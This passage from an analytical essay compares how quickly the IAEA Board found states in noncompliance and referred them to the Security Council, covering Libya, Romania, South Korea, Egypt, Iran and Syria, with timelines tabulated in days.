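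The Council's president had already welcomed Libya's decision in a press statement on 23 December 2003, 78 days before the Board's finding. The Council met on 22 April 2004, 43 days after the referral. The meeting lasted four minutes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Welcomes Libya’s Decision to Abandon Weapons of Mass Destruction Programmes* (2004). The president read a statement that took note of the Board's resolution, praised Libya's cooperation, and reaffirmed the need to resolve such problems "by peaceful means", but made no demands. Because the statement was not a resolution, it does not give a time comparable to North Korea's 40 days.

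Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department during the case, treats Libya as proof that a report to the Security Council need not lead to sanctions (*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, 2009). He notes that the United States stopped applying its Iran–Libya sanctions law to Libya in April 2004, and that Libya took a seat on the Council in January 2008. The example is a good one, but Libya had made its deal with the United States and Britain before the Board met. A state that cooperated with inspectors but had no such deal could not be sure of the same treatment.

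### Closing the Libyan case

In its resolution, the Board looked ahead to the matter being "resolved and concluded". That took another four and a half years, because the Secretariat had to check Libya's account against shipping and payment records, samples from the equipment, and interviews with members of Khan's network.

Libya's first account to inspectors was incomplete, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*. The chronology it gave them in December 2003 left out efforts to obtain designs for a plant making heavy water, which some reactors need, and for other small nuclear facilities. An employee and a former employee of a company that had acted as a middleman told the IAEA about these efforts. When the IAEA asked, Libya acknowledged the heavy-water effort and added to its account.

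On 12 September 2008 ElBaradei reported that the issues raised with the Board were "no longer outstanding" and that safeguards in Libya would continue as a routine matter. The IAEA called Libya's statements "consistent" with its findings when the evidence supported them. It called a statement "not inconsistent" when too little evidence survived to confirm it but nothing credible contradicted it. It judged Libya's account of the first decade of enrichment work "not inconsistent". It also admitted that, despite Libya's cooperation and several years of inspections, it could not fully reconstruct some parts of a programme that had been kept secret for two decades.

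The Board endorsed these conclusions in a resolution on 24 September. The IAEA has no set procedure for declaring a state back in compliance. According to a leaked American cable that Findlay cites, the United States hoped to use Libya's case to establish that the Board should make this decision.

### Romania, South Korea and Egypt

Romania, South Korea and Egypt also cooperated with inspectors, and their breaches were smaller. The Board treated Romania much as it later treated Libya. It made no finding against South Korea or Egypt, so any average of how long past findings took leaves them out.

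| State | When the IAEA learned of the breach | Director General's report to the Board | Board's response | Report to the Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | Late April 1992 | 16 June 1992 (oral) | Chair's statement on noncompliance, 17 June 1992 | For information only |
| South Korea | August 2004 | 11 November 2004 | Chair's conclusion of "serious concern", 26 November 2004 | None |
| Egypt | By 21 September 2004 | 14 February 2005 | Chair's summary endorsing the report | None |

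**Romania.** In late April 1992 the government that had replaced Nicolae Ceauşescu's asked the IAEA for a special inspection of Romania. It had discovered that scientists at the Piteşti nuclear research institute secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, one eighty-thousandth of the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold. Inspectors confirmed the account in early May. Blix told the Board in June that safeguards were not designed to detect such small quantities, but that this did not excuse states from observing their agreements scrupulously.

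The Board did not vote. Its chair stated that Romania had corrected the breach and that the Board wished to inform the Council, in wording the Board later reused for Libya. The process took about seven weeks. ElBaradei later wrote that the new government wanted to discredit Ceauşescu further, and a finding against the old regime did the new government no harm.

**South Korea.** In August 2004 South Korea disclosed, in its first declaration to the IAEA under its new Additional Protocol, that scientists at a state research institute in Daejeon had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. Inspections that autumn revealed that in the early 1980s scientists had irradiated 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium in a reactor in Seoul and studied how to separate the plutonium, and that between 1979 and 1981 others had tested a chemical method of enrichment. The government said it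 had not known of or authorised the experiments.

Although South Korea made the disclosure itself, the Secretariat had suspected for years that it was not being open. South Korea had refused in 1999 to acknowledge the plutonium experiments, and in 2002 and 2003 it turned down requests to visit the institute's laser centre. Heinonen told Findlay that the suspicions went back as much as a decade. The Board made its decision about three months after the disclosure in August 2004, but several years after the Secretariat first became suspicious. The new Additional Protocol seems to have prompted the disclosure, since South Korea found the laser experiments while preparing the declaration that the protocol required.

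ElBaradei reported South Korea's "failures" to declare the experiments and called them "a matter of serious concern". American officials responsible for Korea did not want an ally treated like Iran, but Bolton suggested that a report to the Council would show that South Korea was not seeking weapons. South Korea lobbied hard against a report. At the November meeting the American ambassador argued that the matter was not worth sending to the Council. The Board's chair concluded that the quantities had "not been significant" and that there was no sign that the experiments had continued.

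**Egypt.** IAEA staff opened this case after noticing scientific publications that described materials and experiments Egypt had not declared. They raised the matter with Egypt's atomic energy authority on 21 September 2004 and sent inspectors to the Inshas research centre in October. The Director General's report came 146 days after that first meeting. Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of an imported uranium compound, smaller amounts of uranium metal and thorium, and fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent. It had also failed to declare experiments, some as recent as 2003, in which it irradiated and dissolved uranium and thorium. Egypt said it had not clearly understood its obligations regarding small amounts of material used in research.

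Some people expected ElBaradei, who is Egyptian, to be lenient with Egypt. Findlay reports that he was instead keen to pursue the case, partly because he was seeking re-election. ElBaradei called Egypt's repeated failures "a matter of concern", which was milder than his language on South Korea, and he put the breaches down to sloppiness and neglect. The Board adopted no resolution.

A later episode shows that the Board can influence a state without meeting. Inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in a sample taken at Inshas in 2007 or 2008. After an IAEA official mentioned the finding in a speech, Egypt sent a letter accusing the IAEA of incompetence or ill will. ElBaradei told Egypt's ambassador that unless Egypt withdrew the letter, he would give the Board a detailed account of the incompetence his inspectors had dealt with in Egypt. Egypt sent a conciliatory letter within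 days. It blamed the particles on contaminated transport containers, but Heinonen still considered their origin an open question in 2010.

### The dispute over the South Korean precedent

Goldschmidt calls the South Korean and Egyptian decisions "unfortunate precedents". He accepts that the Board need not make a formal finding every time the Director General reports a breach, but he argues that these breaches were plainly noncompliance. The experiments were sensitive and spanned many years, and South Korea at first acted in ways that could look like concealment. Other states could take the Board's silence to mean that such conduct does not count as noncompliance. He thinks politics influenced the Board, because reporting South Korea would have been awkward while it was taking part in the six-country talks on North Korea.

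He also rejects the excuses offered for Egypt. If publishing an experiment made up for failing to declare it, a state could run a secret programme, publish something about it in a journal and claim an oversight when inspectors arrived. He concedes that neither country's case involved the military or, as far as anyone could tell, a systematic policy of concealment. But he thinks the Board already had a suitable answer in the Libyan formula, which would have allowed it to identify the breach without penalising a state that was cooperating. He proposed that the Board apply the formula retroactively to both countries.

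ElBaradei drew the opposite lesson. In his memoirs, quoted by Findlay, he wrote that the South Korean affair "vindicated" the Secretariat's view that breaches differ in degree and that the Board should take this into account before reporting them. The United States had been pressing him for any breach by Iran to go to the Council automatically. When South Korea, an ally, was in breach, the United States argued that the breach was too minor to report, and so accepted the distinction he had been making. Australia defended the outcome on similar grounds, telling the Board that "not every safeguards breach amounts to non-compliance" and that South Korea's experiments had been small, short and not part of a continuing programme.

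ElBaradei was right that Washington had been inconsistent, and a rule with no threshold would send the Council cases it could do nothing useful about. But his argument from the size of the breach does not explain why the Board called Romania's breach noncompliance and told the Council. That breach was a single experiment, carried out under a government that had since fallen, and it involved less material than South Korea's. Politics can explain the difference, because Romania's new government had asked for the exposure, whereas South Korea campaigned against it when "noncompliance" had become associated with Iran. Goldschmidt therefore has the better case on consistency, although he probably understates the harm the label would have done to South Korea, which feared being classed with Iran and North Korea.

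Findlay agrees with Goldschmidt that the Board should report all such cases to the Council, at least for information. He also doubts that anyone can judge a breach's importance from its size when it is first discovered. North Korea's undeclared material looked minor in 1992 but turned out to be part of a weapons programme, while South Korea's turned out not to be. Goldschmidt reports that Iran exploited the Board's inconsistent record when disputing its own referral.

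## Iran, 2002 to 2006

The Board found Iran in noncompliance on 24 September 2005, 946 days after Iran admitted to the IAEA that it had failed to report nuclear material. It reported Iran to the Security Council 133 days later. The Board based its finding on a report it had received in November 2003, so missing evidence does not explain the wait. By contrast, the Board found Libya in noncompliance within 82 days of Libya's confession in December 2003, when it had already known of undeclared nuclear work in Iran for six months.

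### From a press conference to a breach

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian opposition group told reporters in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. Findlay writes that several governments had been briefing the Secretariat about possible undeclared work in Iran since the early 1990s, and that the United States had reportedly briefed it on these sites before the press conference. Because the new allegations were specific and public, the IAEA could act on them. In September ElBaradei raised them with Gholam Reza Aghazadeh, the Iranian vice-president in charge of atomic energy, who was attending the IAEA's General Conference. They agreed on a visit in October, but Iran gave what ElBaradei called "a long list of excuses" and delayed it until 21 and 22 February 2003.

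During the visit Iran confirmed that it was building uranium enrichment plants at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Neither project broke the safeguards agreement by itself. Until 26 February 2003, Iran had to describe a new plant to the IAEA only 180 days before nuclear material entered it, and the plants at Natanz were still under construction. Safeguards agreements like Iran's do not cover heavy-water plants. Since 1992 the IAEA had asked states to report new plants as soon as they decided to build them, but Iran had not agreed to this.

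The breach was an unreported purchase of uranium. A supplier country had recently confirmed, after repeated queries from the IAEA, that it shipped uranium to Iran in 1991. In February 2003, Iran admitted receiving 1,800 kilograms of uranium compounds. More than half was uranium hexafluoride, which centrifuges enrich as a gas. Iran said it had thought the amount too small to report. The IAEA rejected this in June, explaining that the threshold Iran cited applied only to advance notice of large shipments. The February admission is the best starting point for Iran's time to finding because the IAEA's report doesn't date the supplier's earlier confirmation.

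Iran also claimed that it had never put nuclear material into a centrifuge. Inspectors wondered how it could have designed a plant for more than 50,000 machines without such tests, and asked to take samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran let them see part of the workshop in March and the rest in May, but by early June it had still not agreed to sampling. According to Ford, a former US official, Iran used the delay to renovate the building extensively, yet the samples inspectors eventually took still contained particles of enriched uranium. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with the undeclared gas, after earlier blaming leaking valves for the gas missing from its cylinders.

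### The three reports of 2003

ElBaradei sent the Board his first written report on 6 June 2003, 105 days after the visit began. He wrote that Iran "has failed to meet its obligations" and listed the imports, processing and facilities it had not declared. The United States lobbied other governors for an immediate finding, as in the North Korean case, and pressed ElBaradei to use the word "noncompliance". He declined, calling the verification "work in progress". According to Kerr's *IAEA Presses Iran to Comply With Nuclear Safeguards*, the Board's statement of 19 June expressed concern but did not say that Iran had violated its agreement.

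In his second report, on 26 August, ElBaradei acknowledged that Iran was cooperating more and again drew no conclusion about noncompliance. On 12 September the Board passed its first resolution on Iran, which gave the country until the end of October to correct its failures. It also used the phrase "definitive conclusions", which Bolton took to be code for a referral to the Security Council. Findlay reports that nobody in Vienna seems to have thought the phrase was enough for a referral.

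The deadline had some effect. ElBaradei went to Tehran on 16 October, and Hassan Rouhani, then secretary of Iran's National Security Council, promised him full disclosure. On 21 October, after talks with Britain, France and Germany, Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and reprocessing and to accept an Additional Protocol. The three European governments told Iran that if it carried out its promises, the Board could resolve the matter without the Security Council.

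The third report, dated 10 November, contained ten pages of findings and a 14-page technical chronology. ElBaradei wrote that Iran had concealed many aspects of its nuclear work, "with resultant breaches of its obligation to comply" with the safeguards agreement. He added that there was so far "no evidence" linking the undeclared work to a weapons programme. The American governor, Ken Brill, read a statement accusing the IAEA of dismissing facts that its own investigation had disclosed. Findlay thinks ElBaradei meant "proof" when he wrote "evidence", and that the sentence was technically true but unnecessary.

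On 26 November 2003 the Board passed a resolution that repeated ElBaradei's terms, "past failures" and "breaches", but did not use the word "noncompliance". When the Board did use that word in 2005, it cited Iran's breaches "as detailed in" the November 2003 report, which was by then 684 days old.

### Why the Secretariat left the word to the Board

Before Iran, the Director General had used the word "noncompliance" in every case, and the Board had followed him. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, told Findlay that nobody had questioned this because governors generally agreed that Iraq, Romania and North Korea had broken their agreements and that the Council should know. In 2003, the Bush administration wanted ElBaradei to use the word because, under Article XII.C, a report of noncompliance seems to lead automatically to referral to the Security Council, but Britain, France and Germany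 did not want a finding while they were negotiating. Heinonen, who accompanied ElBaradei to Iran that February, recalls that some governments pressed the Secretariat to leave the word out.

ElBaradei asked the IAEA's legal office whether he had to use the word "noncompliance". After examining the Statute, the various types of safeguards agreement and earlier cases, the lawyers concluded that he could decide whether and when to report noncompliance, and whether to call it that. They also concluded that "noncompliance", "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing.

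These conclusions are hard to reconcile. If the terms were equivalent, ElBaradei had already reported noncompliance in November 2003, and the Board's duty to deal with it began then. But ElBaradei acted as if the choice of word mattered, and later wrote that he avoided "noncompliance" so as "not to prejudice the Board". Diplomats were also reading his reports word by word. In *Tehran guilty of N-failures* (2003), a news report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, a Western diplomat called it significant that the IAEA had used "failure" for the first time, although ElBaradei had already used it in June.

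He had other reasons for caution. The United States and its allies had invaded Iraq in March 2003, and his inspectors' reports had not prevented it. He feared that Iran, if pressed too hard, would follow North Korea out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. People sympathetic to him say he mainly wanted to give diplomacy more time and prevent hasty action by the Council or an attack by the United States or Israel.

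Australia argued at the time that the Secretariat had let political judgements influence a technical recommendation, and an international commission on nuclear disarmament repeated the criticism in 2009. Findlay defends the decision because the Secretariat described the facts and left governments to decide whether to call them "non-compliance", which kept it out of an argument that others would have seen as political. By then ElBaradei probably had no neutral option, since using the term would have helped Washington and avoiding it helped Iran and the Europeans.

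The change of wording affected the timing less than the quarrel over it suggests. In February 2004 ElBaradei used nearly the same phrase about Libya, and the Board found Libya in noncompliance 19 days later. If enough governors wanted to find noncompliance, they could do so without the Secretariat using the word. But the change removed one source of pressure on them. When Blix reported North Korea's noncompliance on 31 March 1993, the Board had to accept or reject his conclusion, and it accepted it the next day. With Iran the Board had no such conclusion to vote on, so governors who wanted to wait could ask for another report. Findlay notes that the Secretariat also avoided the word in the later cases of Libya, South Korea, Egypt and Syria.

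### How Iran bargained over the finding

The Board adopted seven resolutions on Iran between September 2003 and August 2005 without finding it in noncompliance. Each time, Iran had either made a new promise or partly kept an old one. In February 2004 ElBaradei reported that Iran had left details of its centrifuge research out of its declarations, which he called "a matter of serious concern". Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States wanted strong language in the March resolution, while Britain, France and Germany, which usually wrote the first draft, wanted something milder. According to ElBaradei, the Americans and the Iranians both privately asked him to help with the drafting, and the Board adopted a text that pleased both.

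In June 2004 the Board deplored Iran's lack of "full, timely, and proactive cooperation". Iran responded by resuming the manufacture and testing of centrifuges, and the 2003 deal collapsed. In September the Board said it would decide in November whether to take further steps, implicitly threatening a finding. On 14 November, the day before ElBaradei circulated his next report, Iran signed the Paris Agreement with the three European governments and the European Union's foreign policy chief, Javier Solana. Iran agreed to another suspension of all enrichment-related and reprocessing work, more carefully defined this time, on condition that the Europeans did not support a referral. On 29 November the Board welcomed the agreement and put off the finding again.

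In the Paris Agreement, the governments best placed to write a resolution against Iran promised not to support a referral as long as Iran kept the suspension. This tied the Board's decision to a bargain that had little to do with the original breach. In the first half of 2005, for the first time in two years, ElBaradei sent the Board no written report on Iran, with European support. His deputy gave oral briefings instead, apparently to keep Board meetings from disturbing the talks.

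Iranians elected Mahmoud Ahmadinejad president in June 2005, and on 8 August Iran resumed uranium conversion at Isfahan, the step that makes feed material for enrichment. Three days later the Board urged it to stop. ElBaradei reported again on 2 September. Findlay saw no "smoking gun" in that report, which mostly went over failures that the Board had known about for years. The Board found Iran in non-compliance 47 days after conversion resumed. It had tolerated breaches of a binding agreement for almost two years, but acted when Iran broke a suspension that the Board itself described as voluntary and not legally binding.

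### The gap between finding and referral

In September 2005, the three European governments drafted a Board resolution that would have reported Iran to the Council immediately. Russia and China objected that the IAEA could resolve the case by itself, so the Europeans removed the immediate report. The Board adopted the resolution by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions. Venezuela voted against, and Russia and China abstained. Jenkins, by then Britain's governor on the Board, says ElBaradei had privately argued against a finding of non-compliance, and suspects that this cost some votes. Findlay doubts it, and thinks Iran's own lobbying and solidarity among developing countries mattered more.

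In the resolution, the Board left for later "the timing and content of the report required under Article XII.C". It thus acknowledged that the Statute required a report, which supports Ford's view that the Board had a duty to report Iran, although the Statute set no deadline. In the Iraqi, North Korean and Libyan cases, the Board had made the finding and the referral on the same day.

Diplomats said the Board could refer Iran at its November meeting, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2005), a news report from the day after the vote. Instead Russia offered to enrich uranium for Iran in a joint venture on Russian territory, and the Board waited again. The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) explains both postponements as giving Iran "yet another opportunity to choose diplomacy". Iran rejected the Russian offer. On 10 January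 2006 it took steps to resume enrichment, and that month it also began removing IAEA seals from centrifuge equipment at Natanz.

On 4 February the Board voted to report Iran to the Council by 27 votes to three, with Cuba, Syria and Venezuela against and five states abstaining. (Findlay gives 5 February, but the official vote tally has the earlier date.) There were five more votes in favour than in September, and the list of votes published by Iran Watch (2006) shows that they came from Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen, which had all abstained the first time. Several seats on the Board had changed hands in between, but the new members that voted in favour only replaced members that had done the same. Libya, itself the subject of a finding two years earlier, now had a seat and abstained.

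According to the German broadcaster DW, even this resolution put off any move by the Council for at least a month, to leave time for diplomacy before the Board's next meeting in March. Dawn's *IAEA statement on Iran* reproduces the paragraph that told ElBaradei to report to the March meeting and then immediately send that report to the Council. The Board did not repeat the word "noncompliance".

| Step | Dates | Days |
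|---|---|---|
| Public exposure to Iran's admission | 14 August 2002 to 21 February 2003 | 191 |
| Admission to the first written report | 21 February to 6 June 2003 | 105 |
| First written report to the November report | 6 June to 10 November 2003 | 157 |
| November report to finding | 10 November 2003 to 24 September 2005 | 684 |
| Time to finding, from Iran's admission | 21 February 2003 to 24 September 2005 | 946 |
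| Time to referral | 24 September 2005 to 4 February 2006 | 133 |
| Referral to the Council's first resolution | 4 February to 31 July 2006 | 177 |
| Referral to the first sanctions | 4 February to 23 December 2006 | 322 |

The Council's president issued a statement on 29 March, 53 days after the referral. On 31 July the Council adopted Resolution 1696 by 14 votes to one, with Qatar against. It demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment-related and reprocessing work, including research, within a month or face possible sanctions. Iran did not comply. On 23 December the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1737 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, imposing its first sanctions on Iran. Findlay dates this resolution to 27 December, which would add four days. The Council did not use the word "noncompliance" either, and judged Iran's conduct against the Council's own demands.

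### What the waiting bought and what it cost

Supporters of the delay can cite the concessions Iran made during it. From late 2003 Iran acted as if its Additional Protocol were in force, which gave inspectors new information about its programme. In 2005 it allowed them a restricted visit to the Parchin military base. It also kept much of its enrichment work suspended under the Paris Agreement. When the Board voted for the referral that Washington had been demanding since 2003, Iran immediately announced that it would stop applying the protocol, and inspectors lost access as a result.

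The delay also won Russian and Chinese support for a report to the Council. According to the Arms Control Association, winning that support was a major consideration for the United States and the Europeans. Russia or China could have vetoed both 2006 resolutions. In 1993, China's opposition had limited the Council to a resolution on North Korea that contained no threats, and a referral of Iran in 2003 might have ended the same way. Russia and China changed their position only after Iran had rejected the European and Russian offers, and that sequence would have been hard to speed up.

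Iran made good use of the time. Besides renovating Kalaye, it razed a site at Lavisan where inspectors wanted to investigate suspected weapons work. It built and tested centrifuges in 2004, between the two suspensions. In April 2006, two months after the referral, it announced that it had enriched uranium at Natanz. It also timed its concessions to the Board's calendar, agreeing to the October 2003 deal ten days before the Board's deadline and to the Paris Agreement a day before ElBaradei's report. Findlay writes that Iran gave the impression of "gaming" the system to avoid referral. Ford blames ElBaradei and some governors for shielding Iran from sanctions.

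Critics also say the delay taught other states to stall, but this is harder to establish. Libya admitted its secret weapons programme three weeks after the Board's mild resolution of November 2003, and South Korea disclosed its experiments the following summer. Both had other reasons to come forward, so their cases are little evidence either way. Any government that followed the Iranian case would at least have noticed that a promise to three influential Board members could delay a vote for a year or more.

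The best arguments for waiting apply more to the referral than to the finding, because the Board showed in September 2005 that it could declare a breach without immediately referring the case to the Security Council. It could have tried this in November 2003, when it already had the evidence it later cited, and the Europeans could still have bargained over referral. ElBaradei thought that a finding made eventual referral "a certainty", and Iran might have responded to a finding by refusing to suspend enrichment. But Iran did not abandon the Additional Protocol after the September 2005 finding, and in the following weeks it gave inspectors more documents and let them interview people who had dealt with Khan's network. Iran might have reacted more sharply in 2003, when American troops had recently arrived in Iraq, but its behaviour in 2005 suggests that a finding without a referral would have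 harmed inspections less than opponents of a finding feared.

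## Syria, 2007 to 2011

The IAEA's Board found Syria in breach and referred it to the Security Council on the same day, 9 June 2011, whereas it had referred Iran months after its finding. The Syrian case took 1,141 days to reach that point, 195 more than the Iranian case. The breach concerned a nuclear reactor that Israel bombed before anyone told the IAEA about it. Syria cleared away the ruins, denied that the building had been a reactor, and let inspectors visit the site once, so the Board had to judge what the demolished building had probably been. The Security Council never adopted a resolution on the case. Inspectors settled most of the remaining questions only in 2026, after a new government had opened Syria's sites to them.

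### What governments knew before the IAEA did

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until March 2018, and Syria did not want an inquiry. Findlay calls the case "the most bizarre of all" because so few governments wanted to pursue it. The Arab states stayed silent, and the United States and its allies, usually the first to press for action, took months to bring the matter to the IAEA.

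According to Findlay, Israel had alerted the United States in 2006, and by 2007 the Americans had also concluded that Syria was building a reactor. The United States told the IAEA on 24 April 2008, 231 days after the bombing. The Americans said the reactor had never run and held no nuclear material. At least two intelligence agencies gave the Secretariat satellite pictures, and one had evidence of a man at the site who appeared to be North Korean. IAEA staff recognised him from their dealings with North Korea. ElBaradei complained to John Rood, an American undersecretary of state, that the silence before the bombing had made the IAEA "look like fools".

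Syria used the 231 days to remove the evidence. By the time inspectors arrived, it had razed the ruins and put up a new building. Later the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries that coordinates its positions in Vienna, asked the Director General to explain why there were no satellite images of the site from the six weeks after the attack.

Syria had accepted a stricter rule than Iran's, known as Code 3.1, which required it to give the IAEA design information well before construction. Iran's half-built plants at Natanz had not broken its safeguards agreement, but if the building at Dair Alzour was a reactor, Syria had broken its own, even if the reactor was unfinished and Syria never brought in uranium.

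### The only visit

ElBaradei told the Board about the allegation on 2 June 2008. By then the IAEA had told Syria it wanted to inspect Dair Alzour and three other places that some governments linked to that site. Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, insisted the building at Dair Alzour had been for making missiles. Syria agreed to let inspectors visit only Dair Alzour.

Heinonen, who then headed the safeguards department, led a team to Syria from 22 to 24 June and spent the second day at the site. Syria opened every building there "as a transparency measure" and allowed environmental sampling, but it would not hand over documents supporting the missile story or show the inspectors the rubble. On 3 July the IAEA wrote to propose dates for another visit. Syria answered that the visit would have to wait for "the necessary arrangements". Inspectors did not return to Dair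 Alzour while Bashar al-Assad's government was still cooperating on other matters, and for most of the following years they could not have gone there safely.

The samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. In October 2008 the IAEA gave Syria the results and asked for a meeting. Syria declined and said that the particles came from Israeli bombs. This was a poor explanation, because munitions normally use depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium does. On 19 November ElBaradei sent the Board his first written report on Syria. He and his successor sent ten more before the Board made a finding.

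### Why the case stalled

Syria argued that Dair Alzour was a military site and that it had no duty to let inspectors back in. The IAEA offered to discuss "managed access", in which inspectors see what they need while the state shields unrelated secrets, but without result. Syria had no Additional Protocol, which would have given inspectors the right to ask for samples at places they chose. Syria could still have refused under a protocol, but refusing would have breached a specific rule.

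The Secretariat also had little support from governments. ElBaradei wrote in his memoirs that the United States and Britain seemed willing to let the case rest, and he suspected that Western governments did not want to alienate Syria while they were trying to draw it away from Iran. Israel refused to share the evidence behind its decision to bomb. At the Board's June 2009 meeting, its ambassador, Israel Michaeli, accused the IAEA of making "redundant demands" on his country. ElBaradei replied that Israel should be "deplored" for preventing the IAEA from checking the allegation when the suspicion first arose. According to Findlay, ElBaradei also appealed privately to Assad through a Syrian businessman. Assad sent back his appreciation, without denying that there had been a reactor.

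Meanwhile a second dispute took up much of the inspectors' time. In June 2009 ElBaradei reported that samples from a small declared research reactor in Damascus also contained unexplained uranium particles. Syria offered explanations, accepted one inspection and refused another, and in September 2010 agreed a plan of action, which the Non-Aligned Movement welcomed. In April 2011 it let inspectors see a plant at Homs where it had processed uranium ore. The IAEA then judged Syria's account of the research reactor "not inconsistent" with its own findings and closed that dispute. Herman Nackaerts, an IAEA director, told American diplomats that the mixture of "good cooperation" on some questions and "stalemate" on others was starting to resemble Iran. Syria's partial cooperation on the research reactor allowed governors who preferred to wait to point to progress.

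The Secretariat had become cautious by the time it briefed governors on 24 February 2010. Syria had just refused the inspection at the research reactor, a declared site to which the IAEA had an undisputed right of access. Someone asked whether that was a violation. According to a leaked American cable that Findlay cites, the IAEA's legal adviser, Johan Rautenbach, said that a flat refusal would "not be consistent with safeguards obligations" and added that the two sides were discussing a new date. Diplomats in the room thought he had started to say "violation" and stopped himself. Heinonen privately told the Americans that Syria had handed the IAEA "a golden ticket" and that he would have called the refusal noncompliance.

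Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, replaced ElBaradei as Director General in December 2009. He approved firmer requests than some of his staff advised, and eventually wrote directly to Syria's foreign minister. He also stated a conclusion about the building, which ElBaradei had not done. But he did so only after almost 18 months in office, so the difference between the two directors explains only part of the delay.

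### The special inspection that nobody requested

The IAEA could request a special inspection in this kind of deadlock. North Korea had refused one in 1993, which gave the Board a simple case of noncompliance. Western governments pressed ElBaradei to request one in Syria, and the United States later urged Amano to do so, but neither did.

ElBaradei said that there was "no obvious legal basis" for a request. Findlay calls this "odd reasoning", and he is right, because the test is whether the state's information is adequate. By the end of 2008 Syria had produced no documents about the building, declined to discuss the uranium particles and kept inspectors away from the three other places.

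The practical objections to a special inspection were better. The Secretariat can request one without asking the Board, but if the state refuses, only the Board can act. Early in 2010 Heinonen told the American mission that he would need to see strong support for the ordinary inspection at the research reactor before he believed that governments would back a special one. An adviser to Gordon Brown, the British prime minister, warned Amano that he could not "slay too many dragons at once", meaning that Iran already took up the Board's attention. North Korea, the only state that had refused a special inspection, had responded to the request by giving notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. There was also less to find at Dair Alzour once Syria had cleared the site.

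By November 2010 Heinonen had left the IAEA and was publicly calling for an immediate special inspection. He argued that the two sides were at an impasse and that such challenges should not "persist and become increasingly complicated". After the Board's vote, Bruno Pellaud, an earlier head of the safeguards department, thought that a Syrian refusal of a special inspection "would have lent much more substance to the referral".

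Later discoveries support Heinonen and Pellaud. *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (Arms Control Today, 2025) reports that inspectors reached the three related places in 2024, and that samples from one of them contained a significant number of natural uranium particles. Samples taken there in 2009 would probably have contained them too. If Syria had refused a request, the Board could have voted on the refusal. A request might still have failed for lack of votes. But the Secretariat spent two and a half years writing reports that often recorded no progress, and it is hard to see how a refused request would have left it worse off.

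### "Very likely"

Amano's report of 24 May 2011 was the first to assess what the building had been. He concluded that it was "very likely a nuclear reactor" and that Syria should have declared it. According to Hibbs (2011), in *The IAEA and Syria*, Amano evaluated the American intelligence, then looked for publicly available data that could confirm it.

- The building's features were comparable to those of a gas-cooled reactor with a graphite core, the type at Yongbyon, and of the size alleged.
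- They could not have served to make missiles, as Syria claimed, and the layout of the surrounding installations did not fit Syria's account either.
- The site had what a reactor needs, including cooling water from the Euphrates, an electricity supply and a low risk of earthquakes.
- The soil contained the processed uranium particles.
- A photograph and satellite images from member states indicated that Syria had disguised the building's shape before the bombing and concealed evidence afterwards.

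The siting evidence adds little, because many places beside a river with a power line would suit a reactor. The comparison with Yongbyon is much stronger, but inspectors never saw the building and depended on governments for images of it. The particles were the IAEA's own evidence, though they were not enough by themselves to identify a reactor. Yousry Abushady, an experienced Egyptian inspector who had worked on reactor design, told his colleagues that a reactor there was "impossible". The safeguards department overruled him after hearing his case.

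Hibbs reports that the IAEA's safeguards experts were "virtually certain" and that cautious lawyers added the words "very likely". The lawyers' wording then became a reason to vote against a finding, as many Non-Aligned governments said that a probability was not enough. These governments also distrusted the Secretariat more broadly, which was not unreasonable when so much of the evidence came from the United States, whose intelligence about Iraqi weapons had been badly wrong in 2003. However, the Statute sets no standard of proof, and a rule requiring certainty would reward a state for destroying the evidence.

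No earlier finding had depended so heavily on a judgement of this kind. Iraq, Romania, Libya and Iran had all admitted breaches, and the Board had cited North Korea for a refusal of access that nobody disputed. The Board's resolution on Syria, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (IAEA, 2011), based its finding on Syria's failure to declare the reactor. Findlay points out that the finding did not rely on refused cooperation or on the IAEA's inability to rule out diversion. If the Board had cited Syria for refusing access, governors would not have had to argue over "very likely". But since the IAEA had never formally requested a special inspection, Syria could still have said that it had only declined voluntary visits to a military site.

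### The finding and the silence of the Council

On 26 May, two days after Amano's report, Syria pledged to cooperate. Similar pledges had repeatedly delayed a finding against Iran. Thirteen governments, nearly all of them European or American allies, proposed a resolution anyway. The Board adopted the resolution, which called on Syria to keep its pledge, but also found the country in noncompliance and reported it to the Security Council.

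The Board voted 17 to six for the finding on 9 June. Azerbaijan, China, Ecuador, Pakistan, Russia and Venezuela voted against, 11 states abstained, and Mongolia was absent. Fewer than half of the Board's 35 members supported the finding, which received five fewer votes than the 2005 finding against Iran.

| Step | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing to American briefing | 6 September 2007 to 24 April 2008 | 231 |
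| Briefing to inspection of the site | 24 April to 23 June 2008 | 60 |
| Inspection to first written report | 23 June to 19 November 2008 | 149 |
| First written report to "very likely" | 19 November 2008 to 24 May 2011 | 916 |
| "Very likely" to finding | 24 May to 9 June 2011 | 16 |
| Time to finding, from the briefing | 24 April 2008 to 9 June 2011 | 1,141 |
| Bombing to finding | 6 September 2007 to 9 June 2011 | 1,372 |
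| Time to referral | 9 June 2011 | 0 |
| Referral to the Council's first resolution | None adopted | None |

The time to finding depends on whether the American briefing counts as evidence held by the Secretariat. It should, because it included pictures that inspectors could examine, and Amano later relied on material of this kind. If the count starts instead in October 2008, when the Secretariat gave Syria its sample results, the time is 951 to 981 days, still slightly longer than Iran's 946.

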